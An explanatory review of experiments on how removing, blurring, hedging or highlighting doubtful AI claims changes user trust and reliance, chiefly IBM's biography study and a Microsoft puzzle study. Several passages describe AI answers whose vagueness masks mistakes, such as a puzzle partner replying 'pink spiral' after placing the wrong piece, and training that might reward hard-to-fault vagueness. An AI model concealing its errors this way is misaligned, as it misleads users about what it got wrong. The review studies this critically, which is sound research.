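# How opaque or vague AI answers affect user trust, and whether the trust is earned

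## Trust, accuracy and the ways an answer can withhold information

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that sometimes contains false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Nobody has found a way to eliminate them, so a company that builds a product on such a model has to decide what users see when part of an answer is doubtful. It can show everything, flag the doubtful parts, delete them, or reword them so vaguely that they are unlikely to be false. In some experiments, people reported more trust in the system when the doubtful material was hidden, even though the model made just as many mistakes. Whether that trust was earned depends on whether people were trusting the text on the screen or the system that produced it.

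### One sentence in five forms

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), an IBM experiment on how to present doubtful statements, uses this example from an AI-generated biography: "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950." The sentence contains several atomic facts, short claims that can each be judged true or false: he studied architecture, he later moved to Paris, and the move happened in 1950. Suppose he did study architecture but moved to Brussels, in 1953. The removed and blurred wordings below come from the paper, and the hedge and the missing link are additions to its example.

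| Form | What the reader sees | What the reader can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950," with a link to a reference page | Every claim, with one click |
| Removal | "He studied architecture [..]," with the link | Only the claim about architecture |
| Blurring | "He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s," with the link | The architecture claim, and whether he emigrated in that decade |
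| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but he studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950," with the link | Every claim, with no clue as to which one is in doubt |
| No source | The unchanged sentence, without the link | Every claim, once the reader has found a reference |

Removing the wrong city and the wrong year also hides the fact that the model got them wrong. The bracketed dots at least show that something is missing, but if a designer left them out, the reader would have no sign of a gap.

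Blurring is harder to notice because the sentence still reads as complete. A reader cannot tell whether the model produced no exact date or produced one that failed a check. The blurred claim could still be false, for example if he had emigrated in 1962, but it allows for many more possible dates than an exact claim does.

The hedge hides no information, but "I'm not sure" applies equally to the true claim about architecture and the false one about Paris, so the reader can't tell which to doubt. Removing the link only makes the answer harder to check, since the wording stays the same.

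Removing or blurring claims can take false ones out of an answer, while hedging them or omitting a link leaves them in. When participants in the experiments trust an answer more after claims are removed, they may therefore be responding correctly to a better text. That cannot explain higher trust after the sources are removed, because the text is no better.

### Trust, reliance and overtrust

Much of the research on trust in machines builds on a 2004 review by Lee and See, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting a chatbot's statement or skipping a check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey in which 66% of employees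 used language model outputs without verifying them.

Trust usually contributes to reliance, but other factors do too. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system but have no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much.

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. In one of Lee and See's examples, the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Trust can also be too low, as it was among paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Ryser and colleagues describe overtrust differently, as excessive reliance. This merges the attitude with the behaviour, which makes it hard to interpret a disagreement between a questionnaire and a behavioural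 test.

Overtrust means trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants, so a trust questionnaire alone cannot detect it. Suppose readers of AI biographies rate their trust in the system at 3.9 out of 5. That rating may be too low if 95% of the system's claims are true, and is probably too high if only 60% are. The survey *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) therefore excluded any study that recorded a rise in trust without relating it to the system's ability.

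Even among the 96 papers they kept, most tested only whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Someone who rates their trust in a 90% reliable system at 4.5 and in a 60% reliable system at 4.0 has ranked the two correctly, but may still trust the weaker one far too much.

### When trust is warranted

Trust can also match accuracy by luck. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) call trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so a user who judges by the interface will often be right. But that user's trust would stay the same if engineers put a worse model behind the same interface, so Jacovi and colleagues class it as unwarranted even when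 the model happens to be good and the user is never harmed.

This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues also insist on stating what the user trusts the system to do. They call this the contract, a notion they take from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant. For an answer with parts missing, there are at least two possible contracts. The user may trust that the claims shown are true, and may also trust that the model will generate true claims next time, on another subject, perhaps in a product that shows the full answer.

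### The accuracy of the answer and the accuracy of the system

System accuracy is the share of a model's claims that are true before anyone removes or blurs any of them. Answer accuracy is the share of the claims shown to the user that are true. In an invented example, a model generates a biography of ten claims, four of them false, and a filter then deletes the false ones. The user sees six claims, all true, so the answer accuracy is 100%, but the system accuracy is still 60%.

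If the filter had made the four false claims vague enough to be true, the reader would have seen ten claims and the two percentages would be the same. If it had hedged the false claims or dropped the sources, both percentages would be 60%.

A reader's trust in the six remaining claims is earned, but a reader who concludes that the model is reliable about people's lives is badly wrong. The test for warranted trust shows why. If the model got worse and seven of its ten claims were false, the filter would delete all seven and the reader would see three true claims. Some readers might find the biography suspiciously short, but nothing in it would be wrong, so they would have little reason to trust the model less even though its accuracy had halved.

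It seems right to treat the model and the filter as one product, and to trust that product as long as the filter is always on and works equally well on every subject. But readers may not know the filter exists, in which case they are likely to credit the model for the filter's work. Their trust would then have low functional specificity, which is Lee and See's term for how closely a person's trust tracks the separate parts of a system.

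The filter in this example also never errs, which is unrealistic. As *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) explains, it is much easier to know how often a model is wrong than to know which of its answers are wrong. The usual score for the harder task, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0. On realistic factual questions, published methods cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. According to the paper, a model has to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

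If a filter deleted three false claims and two true ones from the ten-claim biography, four true claims and one false claim would remain, so the answer would be 80% accurate. Do and Geyer avoided the problem by using human labels to identify the false claims.

### Rating scales, accept-or-reject tasks and discrimination

Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. For example, in *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked readers of research abstracts how far they agreed with "The abstract is trustworthy" and "Based on the abstract, I trust the research." They grouped both items under a single dimension of trust. That is reasonable for abstracts, but the first item is about the text and the second is about the research behind it. A similar combined score for the filtered biography would mix a sound judgment of the answer with a possibly unsound judgment of the model.

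The standard way to measure reliance is to give people a task in which they accept or reject what the system tells them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this set-up to older research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do.

An acceptance rate is still hard to interpret on its own. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists one criterion under which reliance is excessive when the acceptance rate exceeds the system's accuracy. Accepting 80% of the claims made by a 60% accurate system would therefore be excessive. But a user who accepted 60% of those claims at random would not count as over-reliant, despite accepting false claims as readily as true ones.

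Discrimination, which that criterion does not measure, is the extent to which users accept correct outputs more often than wrong ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) borrows two terms from signal detection theory, the hit rate (the probability of accepting correct advice) and the false alarm rate (the probability of accepting incorrect advice). Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate gives a simple measure of discrimination.

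*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a study in which participants read recorded exchanges between a person describing puzzle pieces and an AI partner placing them on a board. One group saw only the AI's original messages. They said they would accept 79.0% of the correct moves and 78.3% of the wrong ones, a difference, or discrimination, of 0.7 percentage points. Only about 36% of the moves were correct, so their reliance was also excessive by the acceptance-rate criterion. Another group read the same messages and could also see the board. They said they would accept 64.8% of the correct moves and 30.1% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of about 35 points. Average acceptance rates alone would have shown that the second group was more sceptical, but not that it was better at telling correct moves from wrong ones.

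Discrimination is also an imperfect measure, because a person may agree with a correct system only because they already had the right answer. Most experimenters therefore ask participants to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis found that design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and they conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily reveal either. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people may also go along with a system simply to save themselves work, however much or little they trust it.

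*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes two gaps between people and the model. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model and the model's internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model separate likely correct answers from likely incorrect ones. When an answer omits all signs of doubt, readers have less information to help them close either gap.

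### Who made the answer vague

People sometimes call vague AI answers deliberate, which can mean that a designer chose the vagueness, that a model acquired the habit in training, or that an experimenter introduced it. The designer's choice is deliberate in the ordinary sense. A company may decide that its product will delete or blur doubtful claims, which Do and Geyer present as a promising option for some products. They connect it to 1980s research on "strategic ambiguity", the practice in organisations of wording statements to allow several readings.

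Training could make a model's answers vaguer if the scoring rewards answers that are hard to fault. The vagueness would look strategic from outside, but the model need not have intended it, and perhaps the developer need not have either.

Experimenters make text vague to see how readers react. For Do and Geyer's blurred biographies, for example, a language model drafted the vague wording and the researchers corrected it by hand. Such experiments can show how vagueness affects readers, but they are not evidence that chatbots are vague by default or that anyone trained them to be.

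The puzzle recordings come closer to showing a habit. The AI partner often described its chosen piece vaguely, sometimes just repeating the human's ambiguous description, and Poelitz and colleagues had not edited those messages. The recordings do not show why it did this. Training is one possible cause, but the model may also have been copying the brevity of the person giving the instructions.

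## The experiment that removed or blurred false statements

The sentence about the architect comes from the best-known experiment on hiding doubtful AI claims, which Do and Geyer of IBM presented in October 2025 at a conference on AI, ethics and society. They gave 148 people AI-generated biographies in which more than 40% of the claims were false. People who read a version with the false claims removed or blurred trusted the system more than people who read the original. But those versions were also much more accurate, so the experiment does not show that vagueness raises trust when the error rate stays the same.

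### Five versions of each biography

All 148 participants worked at IBM, in 22 countries, and 110 of them had studied AI or used it in their work. Do and Geyer divided them into five groups. The first group (27 people) read the original answers. The second (29) saw the false claims highlighted in orange, and the third (30) saw the true claims highlighted in blue. The fourth (33) read the answers with the false claims deleted, and the fifth (29) read them with those claims blurred. Participants couldn't compare versions because each person saw only one.

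Participants imagined that they were journalists writing about a person they had asked an AI system to describe. Each read four biographies, drawn at random from a set of eight. To raise the stakes, the instructions said that poor work could harm the journalist's reputation. Every biography came with a link to the person's Wikipedia page, which participants were told to treat as accurate. After each biography, they rated its quality and judged whether a further statement about the person was true, using only the biography and the link. They completed the trust questionnaire at the end.

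The biographies came from an early version of ChatGPT. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had collected them for *FActScore*, which measured how often language models get facts right. Their annotators split each biography into atomic facts and checked each one against the English Wikipedia. The eight biographies that Do and Geyer used had 34 atomic facts each on average, of which 14.75 (43%) were false. System accuracy was therefore 57%, close to the 58% that Min and colleagues found across all of ChatGPT's biographies.

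"False" here means that Wikipedia does not support the claim, so a true claim that Wikipedia leaves out would count as false. This definition is good enough for the experiment, since participants also used Wikipedia as their standard. Where two annotators labelled the same ChatGPT answers, they agreed on 90% of the facts.

The 57% figure is not a guide to how often chatbots err today, because Do and Geyer used an early model and chose obscure people so that participants could not answer from memory. Participants' average familiarity with these people was 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. Early ChatGPT was especially inaccurate about obscure people. In Min and colleagues' data, its accuracy fell from 80% for the most prominent subjects to 16% for the rarest.

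### How the researchers blurred a false claim

Blurring took three steps, followed by a round of editing.

1. **Split.** The researchers took the list of atomic facts for each sentence from the existing dataset, along with the human labels.
2. **Blur.** They gave each false fact to Granite, an IBM language model, together with the sentence it came from, and asked for a vague rewording that was still relevant to the sentence.
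3. **Recombine.** They asked the model to merge the true facts and the blurred ones into a single sentence with the structure of the original.

The researchers had chosen this model and prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. Another language model scored the results for relevance, coherence, conciseness, completeness and correctness, and the chosen combination averaged 4.375 out of 5. Some of the output was still poor, and they corrected it by hand.

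Do and Geyer's editing patterns made statements vague in several ways. Some widened a claim, turning "in New York" into "in the US", or "in 2004" into "in the 2000s". Others replaced a number with "some" or "many", or used a euphemism such as "step away" for "retire". The patterns also include "it is believed" and "probably", which are closer to hedges than to blurring because they leave the claim in place and signal doubt about it. The patterns came partly from Wikipedia's guidance on "weasel words", which is meant to help editors remove such phrases.

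Blurring works best when a claim is nearly right. If the architect had never emigrated, even "another country in the 1950s" would be false, and the editor would need something nearly empty, such as "he later made changes in his life". Do and Geyer acknowledge that badly wrong claims need more abstraction than slightly wrong ones. They edited by hand and could decide how much to blur each claim, so their results show blurring at its best. A commercial product would have to make those decisions automatically.

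Removal was simpler, but the researchers still had to decide whether and how to mark the missing text. They interviewed six people beforehand about three designs: deleting the text without a trace, replacing it with "[text removed due to uncertainty]", or replacing it with "[..]". Most preferred the dots, which were unobtrusive but still showed a gap, so the experiment tested only that design. Readers might react differently to an unmarked deletion, or to a mark that gives the reason for the removal.

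### What the five groups reported and did

Ratings in the table run from 1 to 5. "Trust" ("trust belief" in the paper) is the average answer to six questions about the system's ability, benevolence and integrity. "Correct judgments" ("appropriate compliance" in the paper) is the share of test statements that participants judged correctly, by accepting true ones and rejecting false ones.

| Version | Trust | Intention to use | Correct judgments | Opened the link | Perceived correctness | Perceived completeness |
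|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 2.26 | 78% | 58% | 3.15 | 3.45 |
| False claims highlighted | 3.23 | 2.46 | 66% | 37% | 2.78 | 3.39 |
| True claims highlighted | 3.31 | 2.48 | 78% | 60% | 3.17 | 3.61 |
| Removal | 3.87 | 2.83 | 86% | 59% | 3.77 | 3.07 |
| Blurring | 3.87 | 2.90 | 90% | 56% | 3.78 | 3.43 |

Removing false statements and blurring them each raised trust by 0.65 points over the original. The groups who saw these versions trusted the system significantly more than each of the other three groups did, and rated the answers as significantly more correct. The visible gaps left by removal apparently did not reduce trust, since it was exactly as high as with blurring, which leaves no gaps.

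People in the removal and blurring groups judged statements significantly better than people who saw the false claims in orange, but not significantly better than people who read the original (86% and 90% against 78%). The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes both strategies as "more effective in calibrating trust than the baseline". Both did beat the baseline on trust ratings, but the experiment did not establish that they led to better judgments than the baseline, and judgments are better evidence of calibration.

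Do and Geyer found no significant differences in how often people opened the link, or in how relevant, concise, complete or coherent they found the answers. They conclude that hiding claims maintains perceived quality. The evidence for this is weak, because groups of about 30 people can easily miss a moderate difference. Completeness ratings were lowest after removal, at 3.07 compared with 3.45 for the original, and a larger experiment might well find that readers notice the loss.

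Two questions about transparency also gave no significant result. In one, participants rated whether they understood when the model's answers might be wrong. Agreement was highest among people who saw the errors in orange (3.69) and lowest among those who read blurred text (2.97). One would expect this order if hiding errors also hides the model's weaknesses, but it could easily be due to chance (p = .14).

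The p-value for intention to use the system contains an error. (A p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the versions really had no effect.) The paper gives F(4,141) = 2.11 and p = .05, where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. But for the other transparency question it gives F(4,141) = 2.15 and p = .08. With the same numbers in the brackets, a larger F must mean a smaller p, so these cannot both be right. Calculating p directly from F = 2.11 gives about .083. The reported effect size also fits that F:

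$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{4 \times 2.11}{4 \times 2.11 + 141} \approx 0.06$$

So the p-value is probably the mistake, and the result was further from significance than ".05" suggests. Do and Geyer treat it as non-significant in any case, so their conclusion stands. Average intention to use the system was also below the midpoint of 3 in every group. Even the people who trusted the system most were not especially keen to use it, which Do and Geyer attribute to the participants' short time with it.

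### More accurate text from the same model

The original biographies contained about 19 true claims and 15 false ones. Removal left only the true claims, and successful blurring made the false ones vague enough to be true. Either way, answer accuracy rose from 57% to roughly 100%. System accuracy stayed at 57% in all five groups because the same model had generated the same original claims.

Participants knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, so they most likely could tell that the altered texts were more accurate because they checked. On average, they opened the Wikipedia link for more than half of the biographies in every group except the one with orange highlights. Someone who checked an original biography would soon have found mistakes, while someone who checked an altered one would have found none. The test statements made participants more likely to find mistakes,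 because anyone in the original group who looked up a false statement would learn that the biography was wrong on that point. This happened before they rated the answer or the system.

The spread of the trust ratings fits this explanation. Ratings varied more than twice as much among readers of the original as among readers in the removal group (standard deviations of 1.02 and 0.45), possibly because only some readers of the original had caught the model making mistakes. Comparing trust between people who opened the link and people who did not would help test this explanation, but the published results do not include that comparison.

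If this is right, the extra trust was largely a sensible reaction to better text. But the questionnaire was about the system, which could mean the whole product or the model alone. Do and Geyer describe the AI as designed to estimate the factuality of its own output, and for a product that reliably catches all its own errors, 3.87 out of 5 might even be too low. As a rating of the model alone, the extra trust would be unearned. Nobody asked participants whether they were rating the product or the model, so the experiment cannot show which it was.

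Researchers could easily find out by asking participants what share of the model's claims are true before any filtering. They could also show a fifth biography with no filter and see whether people from the removal group accept more of its errors, or apply the same removal to a much worse model and see whether trust falls. Do and Geyer controlled for each answer's original error rate, reasoning that readers might guess it from the number of gaps, but they do not report whether it affected trust.

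### Test statements that the altered texts no longer contained

The improvement in judgments has a similar problem. Do and Geyer drew the test statements at random from the true and false facts in the original biographies, so readers in the removal group were also tested on false statements that had been removed from their text.

A participant who never opens the link, but accepts statements if they match the biography and rejects them otherwise, would get everything right in the removal group. In the original group, the same participant would accept every statement, because all of them come from the biography, and would get every false one wrong. If half of the statements are false, the scores would be 100% and 50%, even though the participant was equally credulous both times and only the text differed.

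Participants did not follow this rule strictly, or the removal group would have scored more than 86%. The rule also works less well for blurred text, since "another country in the 1950s" neither confirms nor rules out "Paris in 1950". Yet the blurring group scored highest. Perhaps statements that were more specific than the biography made people suspicious. Similarly, when Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 people to mark doubtful passages in long AI answers, highly specific details often aroused suspicion. But so did vague passages, which suggests that blurring will not always reassure readers who are looking for problems.

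The altered texts contained no wrong claims, so nobody could over-rely on them. Anyone in the removal group who accepted a false statement was misled by the researchers' question, not by the biography. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people who read filtered answers become less careful about the errors a real filter would miss.

The strangest result is that people who saw the false claims in orange scored only 66%. They could have scored 100% by rejecting the orange claims and accepting the rest. They did worse than people with no highlights, though not significantly, and opened the link least often. Some of them may have read orange as ordinary emphasis. Do and Geyer suggest only that marking up an answer may not be enough to help people understand a model's limits. Removing or blurring false claims led to significantly better judgments only in comparison with this group, so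 some of that advantage may come from a confusing highlight.

### The case for hiding, and when it fails

Do and Geyer's advice on their conference poster is to "hide low factuality content rather than highlighting it". Part of the argument rests on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers do not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. A system that displays a claim while flagging it as probably wrong seems to break that rule. In an earlier study of programming tools, users were puzzled that an AI would highlight its own mistakes, and thought it should not show them at all. Flagging errors can also put people off a useful system altogether, while hiding them makes the answer more accurate.

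The argument for removing false statements is a good one when the filter identifies them accurately. Few people would want a newspaper to print its rejected drafts with the errors highlighted in orange. A reader who needs only a few reliable facts about an obscure sculptor is better off with 19 true claims than with 34 claims, 15 of which are false.

The most important limit, also stated in the paper, is that real detectors make mistakes. False claims they miss would carry no warning, and readers might reasonably assume that the system had already dealt with anything doubtful.

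Min and colleagues built an automatic checker for the same kind of biography. They report an error rate below 2%, but this is the gap between the checker's overall score for a model and the human score, and wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in that score. The low rate can make the checker seem a better filter than it would be, since a filter would delete any true claim it judged false and keep any false claim it judged true. When the researchers used ChatGPT as the checker, most of its mistakes were false claims judged true.

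Two studies of highlighting suggest what may happen when labels do not come from human annotators. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was right on half of them. Some saw red shading on words to which the model had assigned lower probabilities. They agreed with the model more often than people who saw no shading, but were not reliably more accurate. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the parts of their reasoning that drew on facts in the question. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise correct answers, but also tended to make wrong answers look right. Neither experiment removed any text, so they are only indirect evidence about hiding, but both suggest that results obtained with perfect labels may not hold in a product.

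Do and Geyer also exclude high-stakes decisions, where people need to oversee and check the system. They suggest that blurring should be minimal or absent in medicine, because a vague dose or date may be useless. They also exclude "flawed or biased AI systems". That condition is hard to apply, because it is unclear what would count as flawed if not the model in their experiment, which got 43% of its claims wrong.

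Their last major caveat is that people who know nothing about a person cannot tell when something important is missing, which may be why the removal group did not rate its answers as significantly less complete. *FActScore* includes an example of an accurate answer with a serious gap, a biography of Mary I of England that says she was excluded from the succession but not how she came back into it and became queen. A reader who did not already know the history would have no reason to mark the biography down, and a score that counts only the share of true claims would not reflect the gap.

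As a compromise, Do and Geyer propose, but have not tested, letting users reveal hidden text by hovering over it. This would keep the main text accurate, and readers could still see how much the model had got wrong.

### A companion study in which highlighting raised trust

The same IBM group presented a study with a rather different conclusion at the same conference. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an AI answer and a source text to check it against. In the first experiment, the question was which films Beyoncé had starred in, and the researchers wrote the answer themselves so that about half of it was wrong. The second used a medical question and a human resources question, and for each the researchers inserted errors into a correct AI answer.

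All participants first rated a plain version of the answer. The researchers then introduced a "factuality score" for how well each part of the answer matched the source, and displayed it in six ways. These were three styles, each with a version for single terms and a version for whole phrases. One style coloured all the text on a scale from red to green, one coloured only the parts with low scores, and one added the scores as numbers.

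Participants most liked the design that coloured every phrase. With that design, trust rose from 2.63 to 3.31 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. All six designs raised trust significantly in the first experiment, and five did in the second. According to the abstract, colouring every phrase also made the answer easier to check, but this difference was significant only in the first experiment.

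The wording of the answer was the same in every design, so its accuracy did not change. Trust still rose, because the system revealed more. That can be reasonable, since a system that gets half its claims wrong is more useful if labels show which half. But as in the other study, the labels were close to ideal. The researchers assigned the scores by hand in the first experiment and computed them in the second by comparing the altered answer with the correct one.

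Most participants (87 in the first experiment and 91 in the second) had rated the plain answer's accuracy as low or middling, and their trust rose when they saw the colours. The few who had rated it as accurate (17 and 13) trusted it less afterwards. Do and colleagues explain the rise by suggesting that the first group had noticed errors and were pleased to see that the system had flagged them too, while the second group learned of errors they had missed. This is plausible, but the pattern is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems. People whose first rating is unusually high or low tend to give a more average one the next time, so some convergence would appear even if the colours had no effect.

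Highlighting false claims left trust almost unchanged in the biography experiment, at 3.23 against 3.22. The choice of which parts to colour probably doesn't explain this, because colouring only the low-scoring phrases also raised trust in the companion study.

The opportunity to compare is a more likely explanation. Everyone in the companion study saw the plain answer first and then a series of improvements on it, which made the benefit obvious and may also have hinted at what the researchers hoped to hear. The trust question began "With the information presented in this way", which invited people to rate the presentation. Participants in the biography experiment saw a single design and answered general questions about the system. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found a similarly weak response when they showed 5,151 people one version each of a chatbot's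 answer. Some versions included a source or a statement of confidence, but none raised trust significantly above the plain answer. They suggest that people might have shown stronger preferences if they had been able to compare versions.

It may also matter whether people can see that the highlights are right. The companion study showed the source text on the same screen as the answer. The biography experiment put it behind a link, which people who saw orange highlights opened for only 37% of the biographies. Someone who has not checked the source can see from a page full of orange that the system makes many mistakes, but cannot tell whether it is good at finding them.

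Chance could also explain part of the gap. The two groups in the biography experiment had 27 and 29 people, so the difference of 0.01 between them has a margin of error of roughly half a point. The gains in the companion study come to about 0.45 and 0.61 points when converted to a five-point scale. The first is within that margin and the second is just outside it, so the biography experiment may have been too small to detect the effect.

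Highlighting does not always raise trust, even when people can compare. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that splits its answers into claims, matches them with claims in the source papers and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. People trusted it less than a simpler version that only linked sentences to passages in the papers, though they did not rely on it significantly less. Unlike the IBM designs, it showed people what an answer left out as well as what it got wrong.

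The two IBM studies disagree only about whether highlighting is better than plain text. The companion study did not test removing or blurring false claims, so it does not contradict the finding that doing so increases trust. Neither study shows what happens to that trust once people learn how much the system got wrong. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right, the small differences between versions disappeared, and trust depended overwhelmingly on whether the answer was correct. If filtered answers work the same way, the trust gained by hiding errors could disappear quickly when a user discovers one.

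## Vague and detailed messages when the error rate is held fixed

In the biography experiment, hiding false claims also made the text more accurate. A cleaner test keeps the AI's errors the same and changes only how much people can learn about them. Poelitz and colleagues, of Microsoft Research and Harvard, ran such a test with the puzzle recordings described earlier. People who read the AI's original messages, which were often vague, thought its moves were about 78% likely to be right, when only 36% were. Adding a precise description of each move lowered that estimate and helped people reject mistakes. But in other experiments, extra detail made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

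### The same moves with five kinds of message

The puzzle pairs a person, the Helper, with an AI model, the Worker. The Helper sees a target pattern of four blocks but not the pieces. The Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, but cannot see the target. The Helper describes a piece, and the Worker chooses one, places it on a board and replies. In the games Poelitz and colleagues used, the Helper could not see the board either.

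A vague reply can hide a mistake here. The pieces include two pink spirals, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. Suppose the Helper asks for "the pink spiral", and the Worker chooses the wrong one and replies that it has placed the pink spiral. That reply fits the instruction, so the Helper has no reason to object. If the Worker had said it placed the anticlockwise spiral, the Helper would have seen at once that it didn't match the clockwise one in the target.

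Poelitz and colleagues recruited 210 adults in the United Kingdom and showed them recorded games, each up to one of the Worker's replies. Participants took the Helper's role and could see the target. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the Worker had chosen the intended piece, and how confident it sounded. They also said what they would do next: accept the move, ask for a change, ask for an explanation, or give a more specific instruction. Each person was in one of five groups of 41 to 43 people:

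- The original-message group read the Worker's recorded messages and could not see the board.
- The description group read the same messages, each with a precise description of the placed piece added.
- The visible-board group read the original messages and could see the board.
- The targeted-hedge group read the messages with descriptions. The researchers also added an expression of doubt to about half of the wrong moves and to none of the correct ones.
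- The self-hedge group read the messages with descriptions and the same expression of doubt, but on the moves where the model's own uncertainty was high.

The moves were identical in all five groups, and 36.4% of them were correct. That is lower than the 53% in the full set of recordings, because the researchers used only the first two puzzles of each session, before the partners had much practice. The descriptions added about five words to messages that averaged 31, so the groups had similar amounts to read.

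### Perceived and actual correctness

The third column of the table subtracts the actual 36.4% from the average perceived correctness. Discrimination is in percentage points.

| Group | Perceived correctness | Excess over actual | Apparent confidence | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 77.6 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
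| Precise description | 67.3 | 30.9 | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Visible board | 53.7 | 17.3 | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |
| Targeted hedges | 56.1 | 19.7 | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Self-placed hedges | 61.5 | 25.1 | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |

People who read the original messages overestimated the AI by 41 points. They also rated right and wrong moves almost the same, with wrong moves 0.1 points higher. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues would call this confidence unwarranted.

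Precise descriptions cut the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left the acceptance of correct moves almost unchanged, so participants had not just become more suspicious of everything. The drop in accepting wrong moves and the improvement in telling correct moves from wrong ones were both statistically significant. The 10-point fall in perceived correctness is less certain, because it was significant only under the more lenient of the paper's two corrections for multiple comparisons.

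Seeing the board had a larger effect, cutting acceptance of wrong moves by 48 points. But people who could see it also accepted fewer correct moves, perhaps because they could see the Worker's earlier mistakes.

Participants thought the AI sounded about equally confident in the original, vague messages (85.5) and the precise ones (85.7), yet those who read the descriptions were less inclined to believe it. The descriptions must have helped in some way other than changing how confident the AI sounded, most likely by giving people something to compare with the target.

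The acceptance rates can also show how often a person who accepted a move would have been right to do so. For the original messages, the share of accepted moves that were correct is approximately

$$\frac{0.364 \times 0.790}{0.364 \times 0.790 + 0.636 \times 0.783} \approx 0.37$$

This is about what they would have got by accepting moves at random. The same calculation gives 44% with precise descriptions and 55% with the board visible. So better information helped a lot, but even people who could see the board would have accepted almost as many wrong moves as right ones.

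Poelitz and colleagues measured perceived correctness, intended reliance and how well participants thought the interaction had gone, but not how much they trusted this particular AI. The group that read the original messages was the worst at spotting errors, yet it rated the interaction smoothest, at 4.08 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.38 with descriptions and 3.00 with the board visible. It also gave the highest ratings for how well the AI had understood the Helper. A company that chose among these designs by user satisfaction would pick the one that left users least able to notice mistakes.

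### Hedges placed with and without the answer key

Targeted hedges worked well. Acceptance of errors that carried a hedge fell from 59% in the description group to 34% in the targeted-hedge group. Acceptance of errors without a hedge also fell, from 51% to 37%, possibly because seeing some hedges made people more watchful. Acceptance of correct moves fell from 79% to 74%, but this difference was not significant. The targeted-hedge group did not differ significantly from the visible-board group on any measure of how well people judged the moves.

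But the researchers needed the correct answers to decide where to place these hedges. A real product would not have those answers, and a model that knew a move was wrong should choose another piece instead of hedging.

The self-hedge group tested something a product could actually use. In a separate request, the researchers asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They then calculated the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread:

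$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here, *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one piece a probability of 100%, and about 3.18 when all 24 pieces are equally likely. The researchers added a hedge whenever entropy exceeded 1.34, roughly the value for an even split between four pieces.

This rule hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. Hedging at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all the moves were wrong. On the moves in the human study, the model's probabilities separated right from wrong no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5.

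The misplaced hedges seem to have done harm. Acceptance of correct moves that carried a hedge fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of wrong moves that carried one fell less, from 57% to 41%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%.

That rise could easily be chance. Poelitz and colleagues report that none of the differences in acceptance between the self-hedge and description groups was significant, and they give no separate test for this one. In the targeted-hedge group, acceptance of unhedged errors fell. If the rise were real, it would be worrying, because it would suggest that people treat a message without a hedge as safe once they have seen hedges elsewhere.

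The evidence is firmer that badly placed hedges are worse than well-placed ones. Discrimination was significantly lower, by 27 points, with self-placed hedges than with targeted hedges. It was also 11.5 points lower with self-placed hedges than with descriptions alone, but that difference was not significant (p = .14), so it is unclear whether the self-placed hedges did harm or merely failed to help.

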